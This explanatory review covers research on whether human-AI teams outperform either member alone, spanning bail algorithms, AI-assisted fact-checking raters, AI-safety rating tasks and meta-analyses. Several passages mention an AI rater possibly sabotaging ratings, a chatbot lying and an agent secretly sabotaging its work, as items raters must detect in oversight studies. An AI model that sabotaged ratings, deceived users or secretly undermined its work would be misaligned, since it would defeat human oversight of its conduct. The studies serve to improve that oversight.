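Judges who saw the recommendation agreed with it slightly more often, in 76% of cases instead of 70%. But they demanded cash bail about equally often (26% and 25%), and they made no fewer mistakes.

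The researchers counted cash bail as a mistake if the person would not have been arrested again after a signature bond. Nobody can observe this for an individual, but the randomized trial still lets the researchers measure how showing the score affects the number of mistakes. Suppose that 75 out of every 100 people would not be arrested again after a signature bond. Random assignment makes this number about the same in both groups. If judges give signature bonds to 58 of these 75 people without the score and 60 with it, the other 17 and 15 face cash bail unnecessarily. Showing the score therefore prevents two mistakes per 100 people. The difference would still be two if the total were 70 or 80 instead of 75, so the researchers don't need to know the total.

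It's harder to tell how the PSA would have done alone, because no group in the trial had to follow it. When the judge demanded cash bail and the PSA recommended a signature bond, nobody knows what the person would have done on one. Ben-Michael and colleagues could therefore calculate only a range for the PSA's results. Even so, the PSA alone would have led to substantially more unnecessary cash bail than the judge did. It's unclear whether it would have been better or worse at avoiding the opposite mistake, a signature bond followed by a new arrest.

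Whether the judge or the PSA is better overall depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. The judge was clearly better if an unnecessary bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as a signature bond followed by a new arrest. Below that ratio, the data don't show which was better, so we don't know which made fewer mistakes in total. The PSA wasn't clearly better at any ratio from 0.01 to 100. In a longer version from 2024, Ben-Michael and colleagues also looked at new violent crimes alone, and there the judge was clearly better at ratios of 0.35 and above.

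The researchers also looked for a rule for when to show judges the PSA. Under the best rule, judges saw it only for people with fairly high scores and the flag for violence, which reduced the judges' error rate by just one percentage point. These interim results cover about 40% of the cases in the trial.

### Why a better ranking can still lose

The two studies seem to contradict each other because they made different comparisons. Angelova and colleagues made the algorithm exactly as strict as each judge and found that it did better than most of them. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested the PSA's actual recommendations, which looked worse than the judges' decisions. In Dane County, the PSA recommended cash bail in about 36% of cases, and the judges demanded it in about 25%.

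An algorithm can be better at ranking people by risk and still make more mistakes. Suppose 25 out of 100 people would be arrested again if released.

| Who decides | Cash bail | Unnecessary bail | Released and arrested again | Mistakes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Judge | 25 | 17 | 17 | 34 |
| Algorithm, as strict as the judge | 25 | 15 | 15 | 30 |
| Algorithm, with its own stricter cut-off | 36 | 23 | 12 | 35 |

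This algorithm does better than the judge under Angelova and colleagues' method, because only 15 of the 75 people it releases are arrested again, compared with 17 for the judge. But it makes one more mistake than the judge under Ben-Michael and colleagues' method, and it recommends unnecessary bail in six more cases. A court using this algorithm should keep the algorithm's ranking but change the cut-off.

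The invented numbers don't show that this happened in Dane County, where the PSA may also have ranked people worse than the judges did. The mid-Atlantic city built its algorithm from local data, while the PSA uses the same scoring everywhere. Angelova and colleagues counted missed court dates as well as new arrests, but the main results from Dane County concern only new arrests. The city's judges usually decided from a written report before a hearing of less than five minutes, so they may have had less useful extra information than a judge in Dane County.

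In a second trial, in Utah, the judges were harsher than the algorithm. Imai and colleagues analysed 9,855 first arrests in which judges decided from paper files, without a hearing. When judges couldn't see the PSA, they demanded cash bail in about 80% of the cases where it recommended release. When they could see it, that fell to about 72%, and the share of all defendants released without cash bail rose from 18% to 24%. The PSA made decisions more lenient in Utah but would have made them harsher in Dane County, so whether it is "too harsh" depends partly on the local judges and on the formula that turns scores into recommendations.

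Even in Utah, the judges disagreed with the PSA in about half of cases after seeing it. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) review the wider evidence in *Man and Machine* and conclude that such aids have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

### Mistakes or different values

A judge who overrides an algorithm may be trying to predict something different. The judge might care much more about violence than about missed court dates, or hesitate to jail a parent who would lose a job. An override that looks like a mistake could then reflect a difference in values.

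In the mid-Atlantic city, the law rules out some of these aims, because judges may consider only the risk of missed court dates and new arrests. To test whether different priorities could still explain the results, Angelova and colleagues repeated their analysis separately for missed court dates, new arrests and violent crime, and the findings were similar. When they weighted each kind of misconduct by its estimated cost to society, 91% of judges did worse than the algorithm.

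They also analysed groups of defendants separately by race, age, education and seriousness of the charge. In every group, at least 74% of judges did worse than the algorithm, so a general preference for releasing, say, younger people can't explain most of the gap. The weaker judges weren't giving up accuracy for racial fairness either. About a third of judges had smaller racial gaps than the algorithm when releasing equally risky people, and judges who beat the algorithm on accuracy tended to beat it on fairness too.

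These checks answer the objection fairly well for aims that the data can capture, but they can't detect a judge who makes exceptions for people with sick relatives whom the records don't mention. Angelova and colleagues accept that judges with such aims would still fall short of their legal duty, but not necessarily because they predict badly.

Imai and colleagues argue that the usual risk score also leaves out something that most people would care about, which is whether cash bail makes a difference. They divide defendants into four types:

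- people who would not be arrested again under either decision
- people who would be arrested again only if released without cash bail
- people who would be arrested again only if the judge demanded cash bail
- people who would be arrested again under either decision.

A risk score doesn't distinguish the second type from the fourth, since both would be arrested again after release. But cash bail prevents a crime only for the second type, and it causes one for the third. Nobody can observe which type a person is, but under some assumptions researchers can estimate how well a set of decisions does on average. Imai and colleagues let the user choose how bad to consider each outcome, including demanding bail from someone who would have stayed out of trouble without it. They report that this choice can change both how well a set of decisions scores and which decision rule is best.

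Judges may also think about the consequences for themselves. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared bail cases in which judges did and didn't receive recommendations. In borderline cases, a lenient recommendation made lenient decisions 30–40% more common. Albright's explanation is that recommendations change how much blame a judge risks. A judge who releases someone against the algorithm's advice may be blamed if that person commits a crime, whereas a judge who followed the advice can point to it.

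Elections seem to have a similar effect. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain just before the vote. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct rates hardly changed. These judges probably didn't come to believe the algorithm was more accurate and then change their minds after the election, so a rise in agreement doesn't show that people have recognised the AI as the better judge.

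## Raters who check AI outputs with AI help

AI companies pay raters to judge whether a chatbot's answers are accurate, helpful or safe, sometimes with another AI's opinion on the screen. Developers often use these judgments to train the chatbot to produce more of what raters approve, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. If raters approve false statements because they sound right, the chatbot learns to produce more of them.

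Developers can also have an AI do the rating, which is easier to scale and often more accurate. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, give several reasons to keep people involved anyway. An AI that is better overall may still do unexpectedly badly on certain problems. People's values change, and an AI probably can't work out what people want in a completely new situation without asking them. A capable enough AI might also sabotage the ratings. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, add that an AI rater may have the same blind spots as the AI it is checking, as two radiologists trained at the same institution might.

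But these reasons for wanting a person's judgement don't make that judgement any better. As an AI rater makes fewer errors, it becomes harder for a person to find them without also overriding correct ratings.

### Letting the AI's confidence choose the rater

Jain and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, tried to spare people this search with a routing rule. They took 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's chatbot, then called Bard, had given to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. A typical sentence, from an answer about why some lakes are green, would state that certain nutrients fertilize algae. Three specially trained raters judged whether each sentence was accurate, and their majority verdict served as the answer key.

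The AI rater was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that the researchers had trained for fact-checking. It split each sentence into separate claims, searched the web, picked out relevant quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. The researchers also hired 475 people through Prolific, a website for recruiting research participants, who could search the web too. Each sentence received about 5.5 ratings from them.

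Individual people were right 75.1% of the time. Taking the majority verdict on each sentence raised this to 80.6%, still below the AI's 87.7%.

To measure the AI's confidence, the researchers ran it 50 times on every sentence and discarded the runs with a faulty format, which left about 33. The most common verdict became the AI's answer, and the share of runs that gave this verdict became its confidence. If 20 of 33 runs called a sentence accurate, the confidence was 61%. With two possible verdicts, the lowest score is 50%. An AI that keeps changing its answer to the same question is probably unsure, and the scores were a fairly good guide to how often it was right.

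The routing rule used the AI's verdict when the AI's confidence was above 62% and the human majority's verdict otherwise. The top row of this table is calculated from the other two rows.

| AI's confidence | Sentences | AI right | Human majority right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Above 62% | 1,638 | 92% | 82% |
| 62% or below | 280 | 60.5% | 71.3% |
| All sentences | 1,918 | 87.7% | 80.6% |

On the 280 uncertain sentences, people were right 10.8 percentage points more often than the AI, or on about 30 more sentences. Across all 1,918 sentences, this adds 1.6 points to the AI's accuracy, so the combination was right 89.3% of the time. That was more accurate than either people or the AI alone, and nobody had to decide whether to believe the person or the AI. People had to check only 15% of the sentences.

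The rule worked because the uncertain sentences were much harder for the AI than for people. The AI's accuracy fell by 32 points between the top row and the middle one, while people's fell by only 11. If both had fallen by the same amount, the AI would still have been the better judge of the uncertain sentences, and routing would have gained nothing.

Jain and colleagues chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences they tested it on, which slightly inflates the result. The method also beat the AI alone at a range of other thresholds below 74%, so the gain doesn't depend on choosing exactly 62%. They acknowledge that the method still needs testing with a threshold set on separate data.

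### Showing the evidence without the verdict

The researchers then tested whether the AI could help people with the sentences it was unsure about. It judged these sentences less accurately than people did, so its verdicts might only mislead them. But it had also searched the web, and the pages it found could be useful even when its verdict was wrong.

Ten separate groups, with about 72 people in each, rated sentences on which the AI's confidence was 75% or less. One group worked without help. The others saw different parts of the AI's output:

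- **search results**, with a short extract from each page
- **evidence**, meaning the most relevant quotations from those pages
- **reasoning** about each claim in the sentence
- **judgements**, meaning the AI's verdicts
- **confidence**, shown as a percentage and as low, medium or high.

One of the nine groups with help saw a "debate", in which the AI argued both that the sentence was accurate and that it was inaccurate. All nine read warnings that the AI could be wrong.

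The table shows how often individual people were right about the 280 uncertain sentences. The 45% is calculated from the other figures in its row.

| What people saw | All 280 | AI's verdict right | AI's verdict wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Search results, evidence, reasoning and judgements | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

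People who saw the AI's reasoning and judgements did best when the AI was right. But when it was wrong, they did far worse than people with no help, and this loss cancelled most of the gain. They saw the same quotations as the evidence group, so the loss must have come from the reasoning and judgements.

The evidence group did better when the AI was right and no worse when it was wrong. Software had checked that each quotation appeared on the web page, so people could draw their own conclusions from it. For example, a quotation about the vitamin C content of strawberries is useful even if the AI misreads it. The result fits Fok and Weld's argument that explanations help when they make an answer easy to check.

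Search results alone made little difference, perhaps because people could already search for themselves. The debate group was right 64.9% of the time, which was not significantly different from having no help. They had at least twice as much text to read as any other group, and may have ignored it.

Only the evidence group did significantly better than the group without help. But it did not do significantly better than most of the other groups, including the one that saw the reasoning and judgements. With nine comparisons, there is a fair chance that one of them would look this good by luck. The contrast between the last two columns of the table is stronger evidence, because the over-reliance on the AI's verdicts was too large to be explained by chance.

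In a further test, people still over-relied on the AI when the researchers offered to double their hourly pay if they got at least 80% of their ratings right. With this bonus, people without help did better on the sentences the AI got wrong (67% instead of 61%), apparently because they tried harder. But people who saw the AI's reasoning and judgements still did much worse on those sentences than people without help. A bonus had reduced over-reliance in the earlier experiment on how effort affects it.

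### How much of the gain came from practice

To combine evidence with routing, Jain and colleagues asked 264 people to rate the 280 uncertain sentences with search results and evidence on the screen, which gave each sentence enough ratings for a majority vote. The majority was right on 84.5% of them. Replacing the AI's verdicts on these sentences with the majority's raised accuracy on the whole set to 91.3%, which is 2 percentage points higher than routing with unaided people and 3.6 points higher than the AI alone.

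The evidence may not account for all of the 2 points. The unaided ratings came from the first round, when people were new to the task, whereas anyone from the earlier rounds could join this one. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that practice may have contributed.

A later round with the same pool of people suggests that practice contributed a good deal. Individuals without help were right on 82.7% of all the sentences, up from 75.1% in the first round. Routing the uncertain sentences to these more practised people gave 90.3% accuracy, even though fewer people voted on each sentence. So about half of the 2-point gain was achievable without AI help.

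In this later round, the evidence no longer made a significant difference. People who saw the AI's full output, with its verdict and confidence, did significantly worse than people who saw nothing from the AI. The researchers conclude that complementarity is a "moving target". A newcomer benefits from being shown the right web page, but an experienced fact-checker can presumably find it alone. It's also possible that the weaker raters had dropped out by then, which would raise the average even if no one had learned anything.

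Routing still helped as people improved, because the AI still did poorly on the sentences it was unsure about. A company that used the method for a long time would need to keep testing which kinds of help its raters still needed and whether 62% was still the right threshold.

### Questions that are hard for both

Xu and colleagues tested whether routing works on a wider range of tasks. They took 1,886 questions from nine existing collections covering factual knowledge, graduate-level science, long reading passages and detecting deception. Both GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, and more than 420 people recruited through Prolific answered them. The researchers left one collection out of the routing tests because the AI got 98.3% of it right, so people had almost nothing to add.

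On the 952 questions reserved for testing, the human majority was right 49.9% of the time and the AI 68.9%. The best routing rule was right 69.3% of the time, a gain of about four questions over the AI alone. The researchers estimated that a study of this size had about a 5% chance of detecting an effect that small.

People were right and the AI wrong on 8.9% of questions, so perfect routing could have raised accuracy to about 78%. The rule achieved less than a twentieth of the possible gain, because the AI's confidence barely predicted its errors. Xu and colleagues asked the model to state its confidence each time it answered, averaged this over up to 20 answers and adjusted the result to match its actual accuracy on other questions. Even so, the model was often about as confident when wrong as when right. On the deception tasks, its confidence was no better than chance at separating right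 answers from wrong ones.

A second difficulty was that people working alone did worse than the AI even on the 122 test questions where it was least confident. The AI was right on 37.7% of them and people on 28.4%. In the fact-checking study, people had been the better judges of the uncertain cases. Here, many of the questions that were hard for the AI were even harder for people without special training. On *Humanity's Last Exam*, a collection of expert-level questions, the human majority was right 12.5% of the time. Sending such questions to specialists might work better, but Xu and colleagues didn't test this.

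They did try two kinds of help on the uncertain questions. In one, people saw the AI's two most likely answers with a short explanation of each. Their accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the AI's own 37.7%, but by less than one question in 122.

People gained 17.4 points on questions the AI got right and 5.3 points on those it got wrong, and the smaller gain could be due to chance. Xu and colleagues see this as a sign of over-reliance, which seems too strong, because over-reliance should make people worse on the questions the AI gets wrong, and these people did no worse. But the help rarely led people to catch the AI's mistakes. People also tended to settle on the first suggestion, even when the second was right.

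In the other kind of help, the AI divided each question into smaller ones, answered those it was sure about, left the rest to the person, and then combined all the answers. This raised accuracy by 25 points on long reading passages, where a person can look up one detail at a time. It did not help people detect deception. For a conversation about gardening in which a chatbot might be acting suspiciously, the AI wrote questions about gardening but none about whether the chatbot was being deceptive, so the person never got to judge that.

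### Help that made people repeat the AI's mistakes

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, October 2026) reports a larger study of tasks that matter for AI safety, covering 3,957 items from eight collections. Raters decided, for example, whether a plan for a household robot was dangerous, whether a chatbot was lying, or whether an AI agent was secretly sabotaging its work. The researchers collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people and used the most common answer of three people for each item.

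Here are the results for unaided people and Claude Sonnet, an Anthropic model.

| | People right | People wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Sonnet right** | 49.8% | 15.5% |
| **Sonnet wrong** | 12.7% | 22.0% |

People were right on 62.5% of items and Sonnet on 65.3%, but they were often wrong on different items, so the oracle ceiling was 78.0%. On the test items, pairing either Sonnet or Google's Gemini with people gave a ceiling of 78% to 79%, compared with 74.9% for pairing the two models with each other.

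The researchers wanted tasks with room for improvement, so they rejected collections on which a model scored 70% or more in a preliminary test. One rejected task was finding hidden backdoors in computer code, on which the model was right 95.8% of the time. The 12.7% therefore shows how much people can add on tasks that are difficult for AI, but gives little evidence of how common such tasks are.

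Shi and colleagues then tested two kinds of help, based on those of Xu and colleagues. In the first, Sonnet gave up to three answers, each with a short reason. The researchers put the answers in random order and hid Sonnet's confidence to discourage people from just taking its top answer.

With this help, people's overall accuracy barely changed, going from 62.5% to 61.7%. Their accuracy rose by 7.3 points on items that Sonnet had got right when it answered alone, but fell from 36.7% to 20.6% on items it had got wrong. The fall was about twice as large as the rise, but Sonnet was right about twice as often as it was wrong, so the two changes nearly cancel out (0.653 × 7.3 − 0.347 × 16.1 ≈ −0.8).

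These changes don't cancel out for a company that wants people to catch an AI's mistakes. Sonnet was wrong on 34.7% of items, and people with help were right on only 20.6% of those, or 7.1% of all items. Without help, they were right where Sonnet was wrong on 12.7% of all items. Help therefore lowered the oracle ceiling from 78.0% to about 72.4%, so even a perfect routing rule could gain little more than half as much over Sonnet alone.

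The second kind of help divided the task into parts, and Gemini filled in the answers it was confident about. This raised people's overall accuracy to 64.5%, but on the items Gemini had got wrong by itself, their accuracy fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. People recognised 89.7% of the dangerous robot plans without help, 84.9% with this kind of help, and 81.2% with Sonnet's list of answers.

Raters often didn't choose the right answer even when it was on the screen. When they judged whether a chatbot was lying, Sonnet's top answer was sometimes wrong while another answer on its list was right. Only 11% of the raters who chose from the list in these cases picked the right answer, though choosing at random from a list of three would have been right a third of the time. Raters couldn't see which answer was Sonnet's top one, so they weren't just deferring to Sonnet. Either Sonnet gave more persuasive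 reasons for the wrong answer, or the same features of the conversation misled both Sonnet and the raters.

In the divided tasks, people had little left to fill in. On questions about different cultures, Gemini had already filled in 96% of the parts, and in 86.5% of sessions it left nothing blank. People were supposed to supply the missing parts, but they spent most of their time reading over what Gemini had written.

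### How far to trust the comparisons

The comparisons between people with and without help are observational. Shi and colleagues recruited people for each condition in separate studies, and their records don't show that they assigned people at random. For the robot plans, all the unaided judgements came from 11 people, compared with 21 and 43 in the groups with help. If those 11 were unusually alert to danger, help would look more harmful than it was.

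The advice may also have been worse than Sonnet's own answers, because on two collections Sonnet could search the web when it answered alone but not when it helped people. One was a set of 300 factual questions, on which the help lowered people's accuracy by 26.3 points. Without that set, the help would have raised overall accuracy by about a point. It is hard to fault people for using poor advice on facts they didn't know, and help that included web search might have done much less harm.

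Still, Jain and colleagues found almost the same effect with separate groups working in the same period. When people saw the AI's reasoning and judgements, their accuracy on sentences the AI got wrong fell by about 16 points, compared with 16.1 points with Sonnet's list of answers. The tasks and models were quite different, so the close match is partly a coincidence, but both studies suggest that people who see an AI's answer catch fewer of its mistakes.

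### Why routing worked for one study and not the others

Shi and colleagues tested many rules for choosing between the human's answer and the AI's, using the AI's stated confidence and how consistent its answers were over five attempts. They set the rules on separate training items and tested 260 combinations of task, confidence measure and human-AI pair. Even when they picked the best rule for each combination after seeing the test results, accuracy averaged 0.3 points below that of the human or the AI alone, whichever was more accurate.

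This comparison is demanding because the better source could be people on one collection and the AI on another, and a company would have to know in advance which to use. But some of the rules also had the benefit of hindsight, and they still fell short.

Sonnet's confidence scores contained some information about whether its answers were right. Given one right and one wrong answer, there was a 73% chance that Sonnet was more confident in the right one. The researchers also looked inside a small open model, Qwen 3.5, for signs that it was about to be wrong, which helped on some tasks but not on others.

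Rishub Jain helped lead the fact-checking study and led both of the later ones, so the different results don't come from rival research groups. Differences in the tasks and the confidence scores are a more likely cause. The researchers had trained the fact-checking AI for that one job, and they ran it 50 times per sentence. A score of 62% meant roughly the same thing throughout. Shi and colleagues applied each rule to all their collections at once, although 62% might mean "probably right" for a factual question and little for a question about lying.

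Routing gained 0.4 points in Xu and colleagues' study, compared with a gain of 1.6 for the fact-checkers and a loss of 0.3 in Shi and colleagues' study. It did worse on Shi and colleagues' items than on Xu and colleagues' questions, even though people could have corrected the AI on more of them (12.7%, compared with 8.9%). Having more mistakes that people could correct helped little without a way to find them.

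Neither of the later studies tried showing raters only evidence, so they don't show that it would fail on safety tasks. Shi and colleagues recommend it as a promising next step. It may be harder to apply to these tasks, though. Someone checking a claim about strawberries can read a quotation from a food database, but no web page records whether a chatbot was lying in a particular conversation. The nearest equivalent might be to highlight two contradictory statements and leave the verdict to the person, but this would need testing because the choice of statements could itself reveal the AI's opinion.

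### Judging proposals for safety research

Some judgements can't be checked against a known answer. If AI systems are to do safety research themselves, somebody has to decide which of their ideas are worth pursuing, and it may take years to find out whether that decision was right. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether AI models can make this choice as well as researchers do.

They built the test as follows:

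1. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote research proposals in response to questions about AI safety.
2. Experienced safety researchers scored the proposals from 1 to 5.
3. The researchers discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.
4. Baig and colleagues kept only the scores that researchers felt strongly confident about, and only pairs of proposals at least two points apart.

This left 92 pairs. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would agree with the preferred choice 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched it 60% of the time, and most of the others were close to the 50% expected from guessing. These included Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, although both were among the best models on general tests for AI agents.

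With only 92 pairs, each model's score could be off by about 10 points in either direction, so Fable 5 may be little better than guessing. It did better, at 69%, on pairs of proposals that answered different questions. When both proposals answered the same question, models seem to have paid too much attention to how closely each one stuck to the question.

When the researchers posted *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong, a commenter objected that neither the people nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. More time might help either group.

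The test also can't show that an AI is the better judge, because its answer key, like the one for the chest X-rays, consists of experts' opinions. The researchers' 17-point lead means that models don't yet match their taste. That is a good reason not to let the models choose alone, but the test doesn't measure whose choices would produce better research. Jain and colleagues expect fact-checking to have the same problem once AI raters are as good as the experts who write the answer key.

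## What the cases share and where they differ

Some teams of a person and an AI did better than either member alone, and others did not. The table below compares ten of the tasks. "About equal" means within three percentage points, and an easy check is one that takes much less effort than solving the case.

| Task | Better alone | Right answers shown afterwards | Cheap check | Person had extra information | Team beat both |
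| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Box-sorting game | Neither | Yes | No | No | Yes, if the AI's errors were regular |
| Beer reviews | About equal | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Predicting incomes | About equal | No | No | No | Only with estimates of the person's own accuracy |
| Trivia bonus questions | AI | Yes | Often | Some | Yes |
| Labelling photographs | AI | Mostly no | No | No | No |
| Chest X-rays | AI | No | No | Sometimes | No |
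| Videos of bowel lesions | Doctors | Unclear | No | No | Yes |
| Bail in a mid-Atlantic city | Unknown | Only for released defendants | No | Yes | About one judge in ten beat the algorithm |
| Fact-checking | AI | Unclear | Often | No | Yes, with a routing rule |
| AI safety tasks | About equal | Unclear | Rarely | No | No |

The AI alone was clearly better than people alone on four tasks, but people working with the AI still beat it on two of them, trivia and fact-checking. In both tasks, people could often check an answer without working it out from scratch. Extra information did not always help. Radiologists who knew the patient's history still gained nothing on average from the AI's predictions, and only the better judges made good use of facts the algorithm lacked.

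All three teams that saw the right answers afterwards succeeded, but each also had another advantage. The box-sorters faced regular errors, the beer reviewers had an AI no better than themselves, and the trivia players could recognise a right answer. Ten tasks are too few to separate the effects of these advantages.

### The average of 106 experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled a much larger set of 370 results from 106 experiments, found by screening 5,126 papers. Each experiment measured people alone, an AI alone and the two together. To put different tasks on one scale, the paper divided each difference in performance by the standard deviation, which measures how widely scores vary. If the standard deviation is 10 points, a result of −0.23 means that the person and AI together scored 2.3 points lower than the better of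 the two alone.

| Results included | Team compared with its better member | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| People better alone | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| AI better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| Choosing between given options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creating content, such as text or images | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |

Compared with people alone, the teams did 0.64 standard deviations better. So augmentation was common, but on average the teams fell short of complementarity.

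Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI. They cite a study that used the same interface for several tasks, with an AI that was right 73% of the time. On photographs of birds, people scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. When judging whether hotel reviews were fake, they scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI.

A simpler reading of these figures is that people who mostly stick to their own answers will look like better teammates on tasks they are good at, even if they are no better at judging advice. The AI's help added 14 points on the hotel reviews and only 9 on the birds, but someone who ignored the AI completely would have fallen 18 points short of the better member of the pair on the reviews and matched it on the birds.

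Neither explanations nor confidence scores made a significant difference across the experiments. In more than 95% of the human-AI systems, a person made the final decision. Only three experiments divided the work between the person and the AI in advance, and their average gain of 0.22 is too uncertain to tell whether this helped (interval −0.42 to 0.87).

The results also varied far more than chance would explain, so the average poorly predicts how any particular team will perform. In MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together*, Vaccaro recommends that organisations run their own randomised comparisons of people alone, AI alone and the two together, because many organisations overestimate how well their systems work.

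The studies end in June 2023, months after the release of GPT-4. The losses on tasks where the AI was better than people may matter more now that AI is better at more tasks. But only about 10% of the results concerned creating content, which is now one of the main uses of AI.

### When people could learn from outcomes

In *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, Julian Berger and colleagues reexamined the same studies and found that most participants did not have a fair chance to learn when to trust the AI. A typical study had one session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no outcome feedback. Only 10 of the 74 studies gave feedback, and only three of those tracked how people's use of the AI changed over time.

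| | Team compared with its better member | 95% credible interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No feedback | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| Feedback | +0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
| Explanations, no feedback | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| Explanations and feedback | +0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

Berger and colleagues conclude that explanations help only when people can find out how reliable the AI is. Someone who sees a convincing explanation and then learns that the answer was wrong has reason to trust the next explanation less. Without feedback, a convincing explanation may just make people accept more answers.

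The evidence for this is still weak. The gain of 0.30 comes from 24 results, and its interval includes a moderate loss. No study randomly assigned participants to receive feedback or not, so studies with feedback may have differed in other ways. The researchers repeated the analysis with each of the other characteristics that Vaccaro and colleagues considered, and the direction of the effects stayed the same. That makes some alternative explanations less likely, but it can't rule out unrecorded differences.

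Experiments that compared people with and without feedback had mixed results. Feedback made a large difference to people who discussed hard questions with a chatbot, but hardly any to people who sorted photographs. In an experiment with beer reviews, feedback didn't make explanations more useful than a confidence score, although the person and the AI together did better than either alone.

### Ordering stock with a language model

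A newer experiment, reported in *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (Baek, Fu and colleagues, 2026), used a task with built-in feedback. In a classroom, 69 participants managed product stock using real sales data. In each period, they decided how much to order and then saw how much customers wanted. Unsold stock cost money to store, and shortages lost sales.

| Who decided | Profit score |
| --- | --- |
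| A standard ordering formula | 0.376 |
| A person advised by the formula | 0.466 |
| A language model advised by the formula | 0.482 |
| The language model, with a person's guidance every four periods | 0.464 |
| A person advised by the language model | 0.534 |

The last team scored 10.2% above the better of its two benchmarks, the person with the formula and the language model with the formula. Baek and colleagues treat the person with the formula as "human alone", so they didn't measure how people would have done with no advice. People helped most when they made the final decision. When they could only offer occasional guidance, the result was no better than the language model's own.

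The orders show some of what people added. For one product, some deliveries never arrived, but the formula kept counting the lost orders as stock on its way. The language model didn't always detect this and ordered too little. Participants could see that the goods were missing, so they raised the orders without needing to estimate the model's general accuracy.

An average gain like this can arise even if nobody who gets the advice beats both the AI's score and their own unaided score. Suppose the AI scores 50, a weak manager scores 40 and a strong one scores 60. With advice, the weak manager copies the AI and scores 50, while the strong one ignores it and scores 60. The managers' average rises from 50 to 55. Baek and colleagues call this a selection effect and distinguish it from true synergy. The company would still benefit, but each manager would have to know whether the AI was the better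 judge.

To look for gains beyond this effect, the researchers took people's scores with the language model and subtracted whichever was higher, their score alone or the model's score alone. The estimated average difference was clearly positive for one product (0.048, interval 0.004 to 0.091). For the other two it was −0.012 and 0.022, and either could be due to chance.

They also calculated the smallest share of people who must have gained. Suppose 70% of people would score 50 or less by taking the better of their own result and the AI's, but only 40% score 50 or less with advice. Then at least 30% must have done better than both their own result and the AI's. This minimum was 30%, 36% and 60% for the three products.

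These minimums are less reliable than they seem. The calculation can't give a negative number, and each arrangement had only about 20 people per product, so random differences alone could easily produce a figure of 15%. The other people may also have done worse by taking advice, as the negative average for one product suggests.

### What theory rules out

If people struggle to decide whom to believe, a fixed rule might do it for them. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, asked whether any such rule could guarantee a good result. They assume that:

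- the question has two possible answers, and the aim is to get as many cases right as possible
- the person and the AI are both *calibrated*, so that when either is 80% sure, they are right 80% of the time
- the rule turns the two probabilities into an answer, and always gives the same answer for the same pair
- nobody knows how the person's judgements and the AI's are related.

Under these assumptions, they prove that any rule for combining the two judgments will sometimes do worse than both the person and the AI, unless it essentially always follows the same one. For example, suppose the person and the AI judge 100 cases as follows.

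| Person's judgement | AI's judgement | Cases | True answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80% sure of "yes" | 80% sure of "yes" | 40 | 40 yes |
| 80% sure of "yes" | 60% sure of "no" | 10 | 10 no |
| 60% sure of "no" | 80% sure of "yes" | 10 | 10 no |
| 60% sure of "no" | 60% sure of "no" | 40 | 20 yes, 20 no |

The person and the AI are both calibrated. The person is 80% sure of "yes" in 50 cases and right in 40 of them, and 60% sure of "no" in the other 50 and right in 30. The same is true of the AI, so each alone gets 70 of the 100 cases right. But a team that always follows the more confident side gets only 60 right, because that side is wrong in all 20 cases where the two disagree. Averaging the two probabilities also gets 60 right.

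A team that knew about this pattern could score 80 by following the less confident side whenever the two disagreed. But with different cases, the more confident side might be right in every disagreement, and this rule would fail. To choose the right rule, the team needs records of how both sides did on the same cases. Peng and colleagues conclude that no guarantee is possible without such data or some assurance that the two judge independently. Outcome feedback gives a person a small amount of this information.

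The theorem allows one exception. It is always safe to follow a calibrated judge who is completely certain. A team could therefore let the AI decide by default and have the person override only obvious mistakes, such as a citation to a court case that doesn't exist. This depends on people being right whenever they feel certain. In the photograph experiment, people who gave their highest certainty rating were right only 87% of the time.

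The result is about guarantees and doesn't show how often teams fail in practice. It also depends on scoring answers as right or wrong. If the team instead reports a probability and is scored by its squared error, averaging the person's and the AI's probabilities never does worse than the less accurate of the two.

Guo and colleagues try to say when complementarity is possible at all. They model each side's confidence as a noisy signal with a bell-shaped distribution, and consider rules that use only the two answers and confidence levels. They argue that no such rule can beat the better side if the correlation between the two sides' errors is above a threshold. For two judges of equal accuracy *a*, their formula becomes

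threshold = *a*² / (1 − *a*).

At 50% accuracy, the threshold is an error correlation of 0.5. Two judges who are each wrong on 50 of 100 cases reach it when they share 37.5 of those errors. If they share more, then under the model their confidence is too poor a guide to which of them is right when they disagree.

The formula holds only when both judges do little better than chance. Above about 62% accuracy, it gives a threshold higher than 1, which no correlation can reach, so it rules out nothing. Guo and colleagues nevertheless illustrate the result with judges who are right 75% and 80% of the time. They give a threshold of 0.8 at 80% accuracy, but the formula gives 3.2.

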